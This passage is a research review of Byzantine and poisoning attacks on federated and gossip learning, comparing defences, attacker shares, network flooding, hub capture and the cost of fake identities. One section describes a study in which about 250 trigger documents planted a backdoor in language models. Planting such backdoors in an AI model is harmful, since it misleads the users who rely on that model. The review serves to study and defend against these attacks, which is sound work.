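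The defence has not been tested against attackers who know about it, which Syros and colleagues name as the next step. On CIFAR-10, models needed about 50 rounds before they started to improve together, and strict limits during that period could stop that from happening. The researchers therefore switched on the defence's limits only afterwards, which left the early rounds unprotected.

### Comparing received models with one's own

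*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* proposes BALANCE, a rule in which a node accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own. The permitted distance shrinks by almost two thirds over training, because honest models should become more alike. The node then gives half the weight to its own model and half to the average of the accepted ones.

The main tests use 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine, and each node has ten neighbours. About 80% of each node's images come from a single class, so the nodes' data are very different. The table gives the share of MNIST digits that the worst-performing honest node misclassified.

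| Rule | No attack | Swapped labels | Corrupted images | Attack aimed at the trimmed mean | Attack aimed at BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 12% | 49% | 81% | 87% |
| Median | 14% | 14% | 45% | 63% | 66% |
| UBAR | 14% | 14% | 90% | 14% | 14% |
| Self-centred clipping | 10% | 10% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

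Nodes that trained alone, without exchanging models, had a worst error of 29%, so a rule with a higher error is worse than no cooperation. At a Byzantine share of 20%, the trimmed mean and the median both had errors above 29% under three of the four attacks shown.

The corrupted images are a form of data poisoning, because the attackers trained normally on false inputs. Even so, the plain average failed completely. Very unusual inputs can probably produce very large updates, even from a node that follows the protocol. The small loss of clean accuracy that Pham and colleagues measured therefore does not hold for data poisoning in general.

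UBAR, the defence by Guo and colleagues, shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to a node's own, then tests those models on the node's own examples. They claim that it works with any number of Byzantine nodes. The designers of BALANCE, a competing method, ran the tests above, in which UBAR withstood most attacks but failed against corrupted images with only 20% attackers, on both MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images. BALANCE's designers also point out that UBAR has no proof that every honest node will learn an accurate model.

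Neither BALANCE nor UBAR needs an honest majority among a node's neighbours, so the share of Byzantine nodes in the BALANCE simulations could range from 0% to 80%, well beyond the limits of one third and one half. At 80%, only four of the 20 nodes are honest. Each honest node then has at most three honest neighbours, so at least seven of its ten neighbours (70%) are Byzantine.

A rule of this type can cap the damage, because a node can always fall back on training alone. On MNIST, the worst error would rise from 10% to 29%, and additional attackers could raise it further only if their models passed the test and still did harm.

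The proof for BALANCE also requires the honest nodes to remain connected to one another after all attackers are removed. With 16 attackers placed at random among 20 nodes, the four honest nodes left would fail this condition about a third of the time. At such high shares, a good result would show that a node can protect itself, but not much about how well nodes learn together.

### Flooding the protocol that finds neighbours

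In the studies so far, attackers cannot choose their neighbours. Belal and colleagues examined networks in which nodes keep finding new neighbours by exchanging lists of the nodes they know. Attackers can flood this exchange with one another's names, which raises the local share of attackers without adding any to the network.

In simulations of 300 nodes, each honest node sends its list of 20 neighbours to one other node per round and requests a list from another. A Byzantine node sends lists that contain only Byzantine names, and it answers every request with such a list. In most tests it sends its lists to two honest nodes per round, and in the strongest version it sends them to every honest node among its neighbours.

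Suppose 10% of the network is Byzantine and a new node starts out knowing 60 nodes, six of them Byzantine. After a successful flood, it knows all 30 Byzantine nodes but still only 54 honest ones. If it draws its 20 neighbours from this pool, about seven will be Byzantine, compared with two without flooding. The next table gives this worst-case starting share for the two list sizes in the simulations.

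| Byzantine share of the network | Local share if a node starts with 30 names | Local share if it starts with 60 names |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 36% |
| 30% | 81% | 68% |

*GRANITE* counters this by having each node keep every name it has ever received and count it only once, however often attackers repeat it. As the node learns the names of more honest nodes, the local share falls towards the overall share. This assumes that attackers cannot invent new identities. By the paper's formula, a node that starts with 60 names has a worst-case local share of 12% after 20 rounds if the overall share is 10%, but still 43% if the overall share is 30%. When there are more attackers, their local share therefore starts higher and they keep their advantage for longer.

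The measured shares were lower than this bound. Under the strongest flooding, the local share peaked at about 32% when the bound was 62%, then fell close to the overall share within about 20 rounds. But even a short peak can ruin training. In a test with 10% attackers, where the expected number of Byzantine neighbours was two, a node with its filter set for four failed to learn. With the filter set for eight, the node learnt slowly at first but eventually succeeded, and with it set for 12, the node did as well as with the adaptive filter.

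### The same defences at 10% and 30%

Belal and colleagues combined flooding with two model-poisoning attacks. In Fall of Empires, attackers push models in the opposite direction to the honest average. In A Little Is Enough, they shift each parameter by a multiple of its normal variation among honest nodes, which is harder to detect. The nodes trained on MNIST or on Purchase100, a table of shopping records, and the data differed moderately from node to node.

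The researchers mainly compared *GRANITE* with BASALT, which also resists flooding but does not keep a permanent history. They gave BASALT the strictest possible filter, which leaves a node only one received model per round. Under Fall of Empires with 10% attackers, BASALT reached an F1 score (a measure of classification quality, out of 100%) of 91% on MNIST, compared with 93% for *GRANITE*. With 30% attackers, BASALT began to deteriorate in round 18 and failed completely within about 30 rounds. On Purchase100, the decline began in round 4.

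A Little Is Enough did less damage at 10%, where every version of BASALT learnt about as well as *GRANITE*. At 30%, BASALT with the strictest filter made no progress for the first 40 to 60 rounds, because each node had little to learn from with one model per round. Its F1 score on MNIST then rose to 67% before falling to 0.1% within 16 rounds. Under both attacks, raising the share from 10% to 30% turned almost no loss into complete failure.

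Honest nodes losing contact with each other helps explain the collapse. They stayed connected under both protocols with 10% attackers, but with 30%, about 60% of the network under BASALT was no longer reachable from every node after 40 rounds. A stricter filter cannot fix this, because a node whose neighbours are all Byzantine receives no good model to keep.

Belal and colleagues also ran BASALT with milder filters, set at four and six times the expected number of Byzantine neighbours. At a 10% Byzantine share, these filters remove 8 and 12 models. At 30% they would have to remove 24 and 36, but a node has only 20 neighbours, so the failures of these versions at 30% are hard to interpret.

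*GRANITE* did not perform equally well in every test at 30%, although the paper states that it came close to the best possible result in all settings. In its comparison of aggregation rules on Purchase100 under Fall of Empires, only the version that discards suspicious models, not the one that shortens the differences, still performed strongly. The claim that the method works with up to 30% attackers therefore depends on the choice of rule.

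The paper also reports that *GRANITE* needs up to nine times fewer neighbours than theory requires. At a 30% share, theory requires more than 180 neighbours, while the simulations used 20. But the theoretical figure covers the case where all 90 attackers are neighbours of the same honest node, which the simulated protocol makes very unlikely. The comparison shows how demanding the theoretical guarantee is, but does not prove that 20 neighbours are safe against every attack.

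### Capturing the hubs of a network

Some protocols deliberately create hubs to spread information faster, which gives attackers a few valuable positions to target. Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues (2026) studied one such protocol, Elevator, in *LIFT*. Every node reads its neighbours' lists, counts which nodes appear most often and links to the top ten. Because popular nodes become more popular, the whole network soon converges on the same ten hubs.

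The simulations use 1,000 nodes with lists of 20 names, and the results are averages of 100 runs. When 5% of the nodes were Byzantine and each promoted only itself, they won about one of the ten hub positions. When attackers promoted one another, they won 1.34 positions with 1% of the nodes and all ten with 5%. The takeover began at about 2%. According to the paper's introduction, 2% is enough to capture every hub, but the detailed results show a complete capture only at 5%.

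Legheraba and colleagues suggest that the threshold depends on the length of the lists, since 2% of 1,000 nodes is 20, the number of names on each list. They tested only one list length, so this may be a coincidence. If it is not, the threshold would be a number of attackers rather than a share, and 20 would also be enough in a network of 10,000 nodes.

The repaired protocol, LIFT, lets the hubs form and then replaces them once, after 100 cycles. All honest nodes feed the identities of the current hubs into the same random-number generator, so they all choose the same ten new hubs. In this selection, a Byzantine node is no more likely than an honest one to become a hub.

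| Protocol | Byzantine share of nodes | Average number of Byzantine hubs | Average number of hubs | Byzantine share of hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 1% | 1.34 | 10 | 13% |
| Elevator | 5% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| LIFT | 5% | 0.34 | 9.58 | 4% |
| LIFT | 10% | 3.19 | 7.82 | 41% |
| LIFT | 15% | 4.21 | 6.71 | 63% |

Under LIFT, doubling the attackers from 5% to 10% increased their share of the hubs more than tenfold. The attackers kept promoting one another after the replacement and gradually regained hub positions. Legheraba and colleagues consider the result at 10% acceptable because most hubs were still honest. At 15% the attackers held most of the hubs, so LIFT fails at half the 30% share that Pham and colleagues use.

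These simulations measured which nodes became hubs, but did not train any model. The consequences for learning are probably serious, because one proposed federated learning system uses Elevator's hubs to combine all participants' models. Even if hubs served only as ordinary neighbours, they would fill ten of the twenty places in an honest node's list. If all the hubs were Byzantine, at least half of that node's neighbours would be too, although only 5% of the network is Byzantine.

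LIFT's random choice of hubs may also be open to manipulation. The new hubs depend only on the identities of the old ones, so attackers who control all ten hub positions could choose which of their members fill them to influence the next selection. Fifty attackers can form about ten billion different sets of ten, and roughly one in 500,000 of these would lead to a Byzantine majority among the new hubs. A computer could find such a set quickly, though the simulated attackers did not try this.

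## Experiments with a central server or a single trainer

In federated learning experiments, doubling the attackers' share from 10% to 20% has sometimes more than tripled the damage and sometimes left it unchanged, because the model was already no more accurate than chance. Most of the measured curves of damage against attackers' share come from federated experiments, because researchers vary this share more often in systems with a server than in networks without one.

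These curves only partly apply to decentralised learning. A server combines the updates into one model and sends it to everyone, so all honest clients face the same share of attackers and suffer the same damage, and a defence fails for all of them at once. In gossip learning, the local share of attackers differs from node to node, so a defence can fail at some nodes long before others, and the nodes where it fails can pass bad models on.

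### Damage at shares from 5% to 40%

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) tested four shares of malicious clients against several defences. The experiments used 1,000 clients for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 3,400 for the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, and the server drew 25 clients per round. Some of the malicious clients are compromised, meaning that they are genuine devices under the attacker's control, and they use real data to calculate the most harmful update that the server's rule will accept. Others are fake clients, which the attacker adds to the system and which have no real data.

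The fake clients use an attack from *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022). The attacker picks a model with random parameters, which is about as accurate as guessing. In every round, each fake client sends the difference between that model and the server's current one, multiplied by a large factor. This pulls the server's model towards the random one.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, measured the damage to plain averaging with 50 clients. Their attackers train on wrong labels but keep their models close to the previous global model. The two tasks are predicting whether borrowers will repay their loans and recognising ten diseases in chest X-rays. The X-ray task is scored by the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a disease above one without it, rather than by accuracy. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

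The table also includes results for Purchase-100, where the model sorts shopping records into 100 classes. Entries show the loss in percentage points at each share of attackers and, in brackets, the extra loss per percentage point of attackers added since the previous entry in the row.

| Test | Score without attack | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozaffari and colleagues: FEMNIST, update length limited to 2.0, fake clients | 87.5 | 1.4 (0.29) | 3.7 (0.46) | 7.5 (0.38) | 17.0 (0.95) | – |
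| Same study: FEMNIST, Multi-Krum, compromised clients | 87.5 | 2.0 (0.40) | 5.7 (0.75) | 18.1 (1.23) | 39.6 (2.16) | – |
| Same study: CIFAR-10, update length limited to 0.5, fake clients | 78.9 | 7.8 (1.56) | 26.3 (3.71) | 51.3 (2.50) | 53.6 (0.23) | – |
| Same study: CIFAR-10, update length limited to 2.0, fake clients | 83.7 | 44.1 (8.83) | 58.0 (2.78) | 68.2 (1.02) | 69.1 (0.09) | – |
| Dong and colleagues: X-rays, plain average | 69.5 | – | 1.8 (0.18) | 5.5 (0.37) | 10.1 (0.46) | 21.2 (1.11) |
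| Same study: loans, plain average | 97.5 | – | 1.2 (0.12) | 2.9 (0.17) | 17.4 (1.45) | 26.6 (0.92) |
| Mouri and colleagues: Purchase-100, SignGuard | 74.7 | 22.5 (4.49) | – | 73.2 (3.38) | – | – |
| Cao and Gong: Purchase-100, trimmed mean, fake clients | – | – | 32 (3.5) | 49 (1.6) | – | – |

Cao and Gong give fake clients as a percentage of genuine ones, so their "10%" and "25%" are 9% and 20% of all clients. The table uses the converted shares.

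The rows are not directly comparable because the studies measure the loss of accuracy differently. Mozaffari and colleagues use the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. If an attack ruined a model halfway through training, its score would still be its best accuracy before the collapse. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last tenth of training, so their results would reflect such a collapse.

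### Why damage can grow faster than the share

The steepest growth on FEMNIST comes from Multi-Krum, a rule that keeps the updates closest to one another and averages them. As the expected number of attackers rises, the rule keeps fewer updates. With 25 updates in a round, m of them false, it can keep at most 22 − 2m. The attack tries to get every false update into this group. If it succeeds, the attackers' share of the average rises much faster than their share of the round:

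| False updates among 25 | Updates kept | False share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (4%) | 20 | 5% |
| 2 (8%) | 18 | 11% |
| 5 (20%) | 12 | 42% |
| 7 (28%) | 8 | 88% |

The defence therefore weakens as the attackers become stronger. This probably explains much of the rise in damage from 2 points at a 5% share to 40 points at 30%, although the results at 30% varied widely between runs.

In norm bounding, the server shortens any update longer than a fixed limit τ. This defence loses its effect during training because honest updates shrink as the model improves, while false ones can stay at the limit. In a CIFAR-10 test with τ = 0.5 and 10% fake clients, Mozaffari and colleagues found that false updates had more effect than honest ones after about round 1,500 of 2,000.

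Suppose f of n clients are attackers, all honest updates point in one direction, and all false updates point in the opposite direction with length τ, the upper limit. The model then stops improving once the honest updates have shrunk to τ·f/(n − f). That is 5% of the limit when attackers make up 5% of clients, 11% at a share of 10%, 25% at 20% and 43% at 30%. More attackers therefore make training stop earlier, with a less accurate model. Real honest updates also partly cancel one another out, so training would stop even sooner.

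A higher limit lets false updates change the model more. With 10% fake clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 58 points at a limit of 2.0 and by 26 points at a limit of 0.5. But the stricter limit lowered accuracy by about 5 points when nobody attacked.

### Why damage levels off

A model that guesses among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gets about 10% right, so an attack on a model with 83.7% accuracy can lower it by only about 73.7 points. In the test with a limit of 2.0, fake clients came within 5 points of that maximum at a share of 30%. Compromised clients reached it at a share of only 5%, and the drop was exactly the same at 10%, 20% and 30%. Someone who tested only these shares of compromised clients could wrongly conclude that the number of attackers makes no difference.

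The SignGuard result is also close to the maximum possible accuracy loss. At a 20% share of attackers, the model was about 1.5% accurate, and guessing among 100 classes gives 1%. If the loss had kept growing at its initial rate of 4.5 accuracy points per percentage point of attackers, it would have reached this level at a share of about 16%. The two measurements therefore fit proportional growth up to the maximum, but they also fit a sudden jump anywhere between 5% and 20%.

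Damage to the model's parameters can grow in proportion to the attackers' share even while the loss of accuracy levels off. In the trimmed-mean test, Cao and Gong let the server remove as many values from each end as there were fake clients. If 1,000 honest values for a parameter follow a bell curve and 100 fake clients send very high ones, the rule removes the 100 false values and the 100 lowest honest ones. The average of the rest is then about 0.20 standard deviations too high. With 250 fake clients, the error is about 0.42 standard deviations. The error and the attackers' share of all clients both roughly double, but the loss of accuracy rises only from 32 to 49 points.

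The CIFAR-10 test with a limit of 0.5 shows both patterns in one curve. The loss per added percentage point rises from 1.6 to 3.7, then falls to 2.5 and 0.2. The FEMNIST tests may cover only the lower part of a similar S-shaped curve, and the CIFAR-10 test with a limit of 2.0 only the upper part. Whether doubling the number of attackers more than doubles the damage would then depend on which part of the curve a test covers.

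### Sudden failures of filters

A filter that accepts or rejects whole updates can fail abruptly, because any false update it accepts keeps its full effect. SignGuard, for example, counts the positive, negative and zero entries in each update, groups updates with similar counts and averages the largest group.

Mouri and colleagues designed their attack to get past such filters. Each attacker trains honestly, then shifts its model in a harmful direction by an amount based on how much the global model changed between recent rounds. On MNIST, the attack broke five defences with only 5% of participants attacking, including SignGuard and FLAME, which rejects updates too far from the current model. Earlier attacks needed about 20% to do comparable damage.

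With 20% attackers on MNIST, SignGuard lost 81 points to this attack and FLAME lost 79, but the median lost only 12 and the trimmed mean 15. Mouri and colleagues explain that the median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they can limit parts of a false update even if they miss others. The share at which a filter fails also depends heavily on the attack, as SignGuard lost only 4 points to the fake-client attack at the same 20% share.

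Better information can increase the damage attackers do, as can a larger share of clients. In a CIFAR-10 test by Mozaffari and colleagues, attackers made up 10% of clients and the server used Multi-Krum. Fake clients with no real data reduced accuracy by 1.3 points. When the attacker compromised one genuine client and used its images to generate new ones for 110 fake clients, the loss rose to 35 points. With 100 compromised clients, it was 49. By comparison, tripling the share of fake clients with no real data raised the loss only from 1.3 to 8 points.

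With five compromised clients, the loss was 48 points when the attacker used generated images and 6.5 points when it copied the real ones. Mozaffari and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. They argue that copied data produce very similar updates, which are easier to detect and reveal little about what the server will accept.

### How random sampling changes the share

In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the damage to plain averaging grows faster than the attackers' share of clients. This may be because the share varies by chance from round to round. The server draws five of the 50 clients each round. The chance that at least three of the five are attackers is 0.5% when attackers make up 10% of all clients, 5% at a share of 20%, 15% at 30% and 31% at 40%. The loan task has only two possible answers, so a round dominated by wrong labels can train the model to predict the opposite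 of the correct answer.

The loan results also vary greatly between runs. At a 30% share, mean accuracy over five runs was 80%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Four runs at 90% and one at 40% would give almost the same figures. The average loss of 17 points may not describe any single run, and the apparent jump between 20% and 30% is uncertain. The X-ray results are more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points at a 30% share, and their loss rises more smoothly.

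Dong and colleagues reduced the damage by letting the other 45 clients vote on each new model after testing it on their own data. If the majority rejects it, the system keeps the previous model, and the clients that trained in that round lose a deposit. With 40% attackers, the loss on X-rays fell from 21.2 to 2.2 points. Clients that run out of deposits have to leave, so the 40% is only the attackers' initial share. The attackers in these tests always voted honestly, but even if all 20 had voted dishonestly, at least 25 honest clients would have voted against them.

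Some experiments remove much of this effect by giving the server information it would not normally have. Cao and Gong found that varying the share of clients drawn per round from 1% to 100% made little difference to their attack on the trimmed mean. However, their server knew how many fake clients it had drawn each round and adjusted the rule accordingly. Mozaffari and colleagues made the same assumption for the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. A real server would have to guess that number, and a guess based on the average share would often be too low.

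The median does not need this information, but it fails when attackers are a majority of the clients in a round. With 25 clients per round and 30% attackers overall, this happens in about 1.7% of rounds, or more than 30 times in 2,000 rounds. With 20% attackers, the expected number is less than one. Mozaffari and colleagues report the highest accuracy in any round, which may hide much of the damage from rounds where attackers hold a majority.

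### Why backdoors can succeed with few attackers

A backdoor's success rate can level off near 100% at a small share of attackers, possibly because honest training does little to oppose it. The backdoor only adds a response to a trigger that honest data rarely contain, whereas an untargeted attack has to keep the model from learning what every honest client is training it to do.

Suppose each attacker strengthens the backdoor by the same amount per round, and the server averages all updates. The backdoor then grows at a rate proportional to the attackers' share, so halving that share doubles the number of rounds needed to reach a given strength. If training lasts long enough, attacker shares of 5% and 10% can both lead to almost complete success.

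This fits the peer-to-peer tests by Syros and colleagues, in which attackers making up 5% of participants succeeded almost completely. But if honest training gradually erases the backdoor, the attackers have to reinforce it faster than it fades, and a small share of attackers may never succeed. Even a 30% share does not guarantee success, as the mostly weak backdoors in the simulations by Pham and colleagues show.

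### Does the number of attackers matter more than their share?

Most of these experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of attackers from that of their share, because the two rise together. When an attacker adds fake clients, however, the number rises faster than the share because the total number of clients also grows. In the FEMNIST test with a length limit of 2.0, Mozaffari and colleagues needed 179 fake clients for a 5% share and 1,458 for 30%. The share rose sixfold, the number eightfold and the damage almost twelvefold. The loss per 100 fake clients was 0.8 points at the lowest share and 1.2 at the highest, so damage rose less steeply with the number of attackers than with their share.

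Mouri and colleagues kept the share of attackers at 20% and tested Purchase-100 with both 100 and 10,000 clients. The number of attackers rose from 20 to 2,000, but the server drew only 100 clients per round in the larger system, so about 20 attackers still took part each time. The loss rose from 17 to 40 points under Multi-Krum and from 43 to 61 under the trimmed mean, but fell from 56 to 11 under FoolsGold. Two other differences between the systems could also explain these changes. The server drew clients at random only in the larger system, and if the data were split equally, each client there had about 16 records instead of nearly 1,600.

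The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data, and the clearest evidence comes from language models trained by a single organisation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random text, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

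The share of poisoned text therefore fell more than 20-fold with little effect on the backdoor. This does not show that the same number would be enough for much larger models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish.

A likely explanation is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the backdoor. More text also means more training steps, and the model still learns from all 250 poisoned documents. Extra honest nodes in a network do dilute the backdoor, because their models are averaged with the attackers'. They train at the same time as the other nodes, so they don't make training longer. In the simple model above, 30 attackers among 150 nodes would need 1.5 times as many rounds as 30 among 100 to reach the same backdoor strength.

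A document also has far less power than a Byzantine node. It cannot multiply its own influence by ten, send different messages to different neighbours or send a poisoned model in every round. A single collection of text also has no equivalent of a node's position in a network.

The figure of 250 is therefore specific to those language-model experiments. In the sweep by Pham and colleagues, five attackers with 250 poisoned images between them had almost no effect.

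## What share an attacker could hold in a deployed system

A 30% Byzantine share would be almost impossible to obtain in a phone app with a billion users, but it might cost less than $100 in a small network that anyone can join. Most of the difference comes from the size of the network and the price of each identity. Researchers' estimates of a realistic share range from 0.01% to more than 10%. These estimates are based on expert judgement and assumed prices, not on counts of attackers in running systems.

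### The case against high shares

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that published attacks on federated learning assume control of up to 25% of clients, and published defences assume up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. An attacker would need to control about 250 million phones for a 25% share and 300 million for 30%.

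An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent access to infected devices, or infect a popular app. The attacker would then need to evade security software and employ engineers to keep up with changes to the training system. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with this much access to phones could make more money from it in other ways, such as stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share, but would probably control the server too.

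They therefore recommend assuming that at most 0.1% of clients poison their data and at most 0.01% send manipulated parameters. The second limit is lower because sending manipulated parameters requires breaking into the device. For an app with a billion installations, these limits are 1 million and 100,000 phones. At $25 each, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million. To reach 30% by adding new phones to the existing billion, an attacker would need about 429 million, costing $10.7 billion.

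These limits come from surveys of federated learning and discussions among experts, including at a Google workshop in 2020. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they probably had a good idea of how hard such attacks are. But the limits are still judgements, because they aren't based on a count of compromised phones.

### What happened at these low shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on systems with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, where the server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points on a set of shopping records. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on the shopping records. The paper's results for handwritten characters are inconsistent. The losses from data and model poisoning are 2 and 10 points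 respectively in the introduction, but about 5 and 2 in a later section.

With robust rules, the loss was at most one point at these shares, and under one point in most tests even when attackers made up 1% of clients. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending manipulated parameters, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points.

The conclusion that plain averaging is "highly robust" is much less well supported. One manipulated update can ruin the average, so the model's safety depends on how rarely the server draws an attacker. In the CIFAR-10 test, the server made 25,000 draws during training. If 0.01% of clients are attackers, it would draw one 2.5 times on average, and the chance of drawing at least one is 92%. Shejwalkar and colleagues also report the highest accuracy reached in any round, which can hide a later collapse,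 though an operator who noticed the collapse could restore an earlier copy of the model.

Large systems also draw more clients per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the upper end for deployed systems at 5,000. With that many clients, a 0.01% share would put at least one attacker in 39% of rounds, compared with 0.5% when the server draws 50. They also found in their tests that drawing more clients makes model poisoning more harmful under plain averaging. The result for plain averaging may therefore not hold in the largest systems, where such low shares are most realistic.

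The experiments also leave out backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor despite current defences, although it does little as an untargeted attack. Their reassuring results therefore do not cover the kind of attack that Pham and colleagues simulated.

Gossip learning lacks the protection of random selection by a server, because a Byzantine node can send models to its neighbours throughout training. Suppose 0.1% of a large network is Byzantine and each node has 20 randomly drawn neighbours. If the neighbours never change, about 2% of honest nodes have a Byzantine neighbour. If every node draws new neighbours each round, about 63% of honest nodes will have had at least one after 50 rounds. The argument about the cost of phones applies to gossip learning as well as to systems with a server, but the measured losses apply only to systems with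 a server.

### Fake clients and the reply to the objection

Cao and Gong replied in 2022 with two objections. The first is that security depends on the worst case, and an attacker selected near the end of training can do serious damage that honest clients have no time to repair. If each round uses 50 clients and 0.01% of all clients are attackers, the chance that at least one attacker takes part in the last ten rounds is about 5%.

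Their second objection is that an attacker doesn't need to break into any phones. Emulators, programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer, can run many fake clients on one machine. The attacker fully controls them and has no security software to evade.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker operates many false identities. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that deployed systems already prevent this, and argue that a company unable to keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning. They cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. The figure suggests that fake accounts were easy to create, but it does not show how many any one operator controlled at a time, or what share of users were fake.

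The two sides are partly describing different systems. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that an attacker cannot add large numbers of fake clients to well-protected apps such as Gboard or Apple's Siri, but they consider applications built on other companies' software more vulnerable. They say research on compromised devices usually assumes an attacker share below 1%, while research on fake clients usually assumes one above 10%.

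Later papers have not settled on a realistic range. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) present an attack that changes only the order in which a client trains on its own, correctly labelled data. They say they follow the settings of deployed systems, but they allow up to 10% of clients to be compromised. That is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend for data poisoning, and would mean 100 million phones in an app with a billion installations. Even the bottom of the 1% to 10% range that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026 is ten times that limit.

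### The price of a 30% share

Mozaffari and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack on devices such as traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers. They assume that access to an infected device costs $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application and holds real data. The attacker therefore buys access to 100 devices, for $100, to obtain one compromised client. A fake client can use any device, so it costs $1.

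Adding fake clients enlarges the system, while compromising existing ones does not. To reach a share s of a system with h honest clients, an attacker must add h·s/(1 − s) fake clients. For 3,400 honest clients and a share of 30%, this is 1,458, rounded up.

| Byzantine share | Fake clients added to 3,400 honest ones | Cost | Clients compromised out of 3,400 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | $179 | 170 | $17,000 |
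| 10% | 378 | $378 | 340 | $34,000 |
| 20% | 850 | $850 | 680 | $68,000 |
| 30% | 1,458 | $1,458 | 1,020 | $102,000 |

The cost of compromising clients is proportional to their share, but the cost of adding fake ones rises faster than their share. Doubling the share of fake clients from 10% to 20% costs 2.25 times as much, and doubling it from 30% to 60% would cost 3.5 times as much, though a 60% share would still cost only $5,100.

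An attacker can also combine the two methods. For $1,700, the attacker buys 1,700 devices, of which 17 should hold real data. Software then generates similar data for 1,433 fake clients, which brings the attacker's share to 30%. When the server used the median, this attack caused a loss of 28 percentage points, almost as much as the 32 caused by the $102,000 attack.

All these prices are rough assumptions. If one device in ten had the application, a compromised client would cost $10 and a 30% share $10,200. The assumed $100 is four times the phone price Shejwalkar and colleagues give. Neither figure includes the cost of keeping the devices running and undetected.

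In a 100-node network like those of Pham and colleagues, an attacker would pay $30 for 30 fake nodes at $1 each, or $750 if each node needed its own $25 phone. A 30% share is therefore a realistic assumption for a small network that admits anyone, if somebody has a reason to attack it.

### Small groups of hospitals or banks

Federated learning is also used by small groups of organisations, where a few members make up a large share. Three hospitals in a group of ten are 30%, and one bank in a group of three is 33%. Shejwalkar and colleagues say these groups usually have two to 100 members.

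They nevertheless consider model poisoning in these groups unlikely. Members employ professionals to maintain their software, and any who conspired to poison the model would risk being sued for breach of contract. An outside attacker would have to break into several organisations and keep access throughout training, which is harder than a brief intrusion to steal data.

This argument is weaker for the smallest groups. Suppose that each member independently has a 1% chance of being compromised during training. The chance that at least three of ten members are compromised is about 1 in 9,000, but the chance that at least one of three is compromised is about 3%. Break-ins also may not be independent. If several hospitals use the same software supplier, an attacker who compromises it may reach all of them.

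Poisoned records from customers or patients seem less dangerous. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that trained on data from many users, a small share of whom supplied false records. Untargeted attacks had no effect, even with plain averaging, because honest records greatly outnumbered false ones. This was true whether the false records were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations.

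### Identities and computing power in open networks

A network with no server and no membership list needs some other way to limit identities. Belal and colleagues assume the 30% Byzantine share, and *GRANITE* does not stop attackers from exceeding it by inventing new identities. At that share, 90 of the 300 nodes in their network are Byzantine. If the attackers added 121 identities, 211 of the 421 nodes would be Byzantine, which is more than half and so not allowed by their definition of resilience. At $1 each, the new identities would cost $121.

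According to *AUPE* (2026), which proposes a protocol for choosing peers, another such protocol, BASALT, becomes less effective once more than 20% of nodes are Byzantine. The paper also mentions a known attack on Bitcoin's network in which Byzantine nodes take over all of an honest node's connections. The Byzantine share among that node's peers is then 100%, whatever the share in the whole network. The attack shows a weakness in how nodes choose their peers, but it is not evidence of how much of Bitcoin's network any attacker has controlled.

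A network can make influence depend on how much computing a participant contributes. A thousand fake nodes on one computer would then have no more influence than a single node on that computer, but anyone with enough hardware could still obtain a large share of the influence.

Figures from volunteer computing give a rough idea of how much hardware that would take. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) compares Folding@home, the largest volunteer network, with Meta's planned purchases. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations per second) in March 2020, with more than 2 million devices. Meta planned to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, with a theoretical peak of about 350 exaFLOPS.

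On these figures, about 500 H100 chips would have supplied 30% of the combined capacity if they had joined Folding@home at its peak. The real number would probably be higher, because chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum speed and the two totals use different levels of numerical precision. A single well-funded participant could therefore hold a large share of a volunteer network, though this comparison is not evidence that anyone has used such a share to poison a model.

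### Open training of language models

Some developers want to train large language models on strangers' computers, connected over the internet. Long, of Pluralis Research, proposes rewarding contributors with part-ownership of the model. He warns that rewards give participants a reason to fake their calculations and collect the payment anyway. Others may try to sabotage the model or take control of the network. The share of dishonest nodes could therefore be higher than in a project run by unpaid volunteers.

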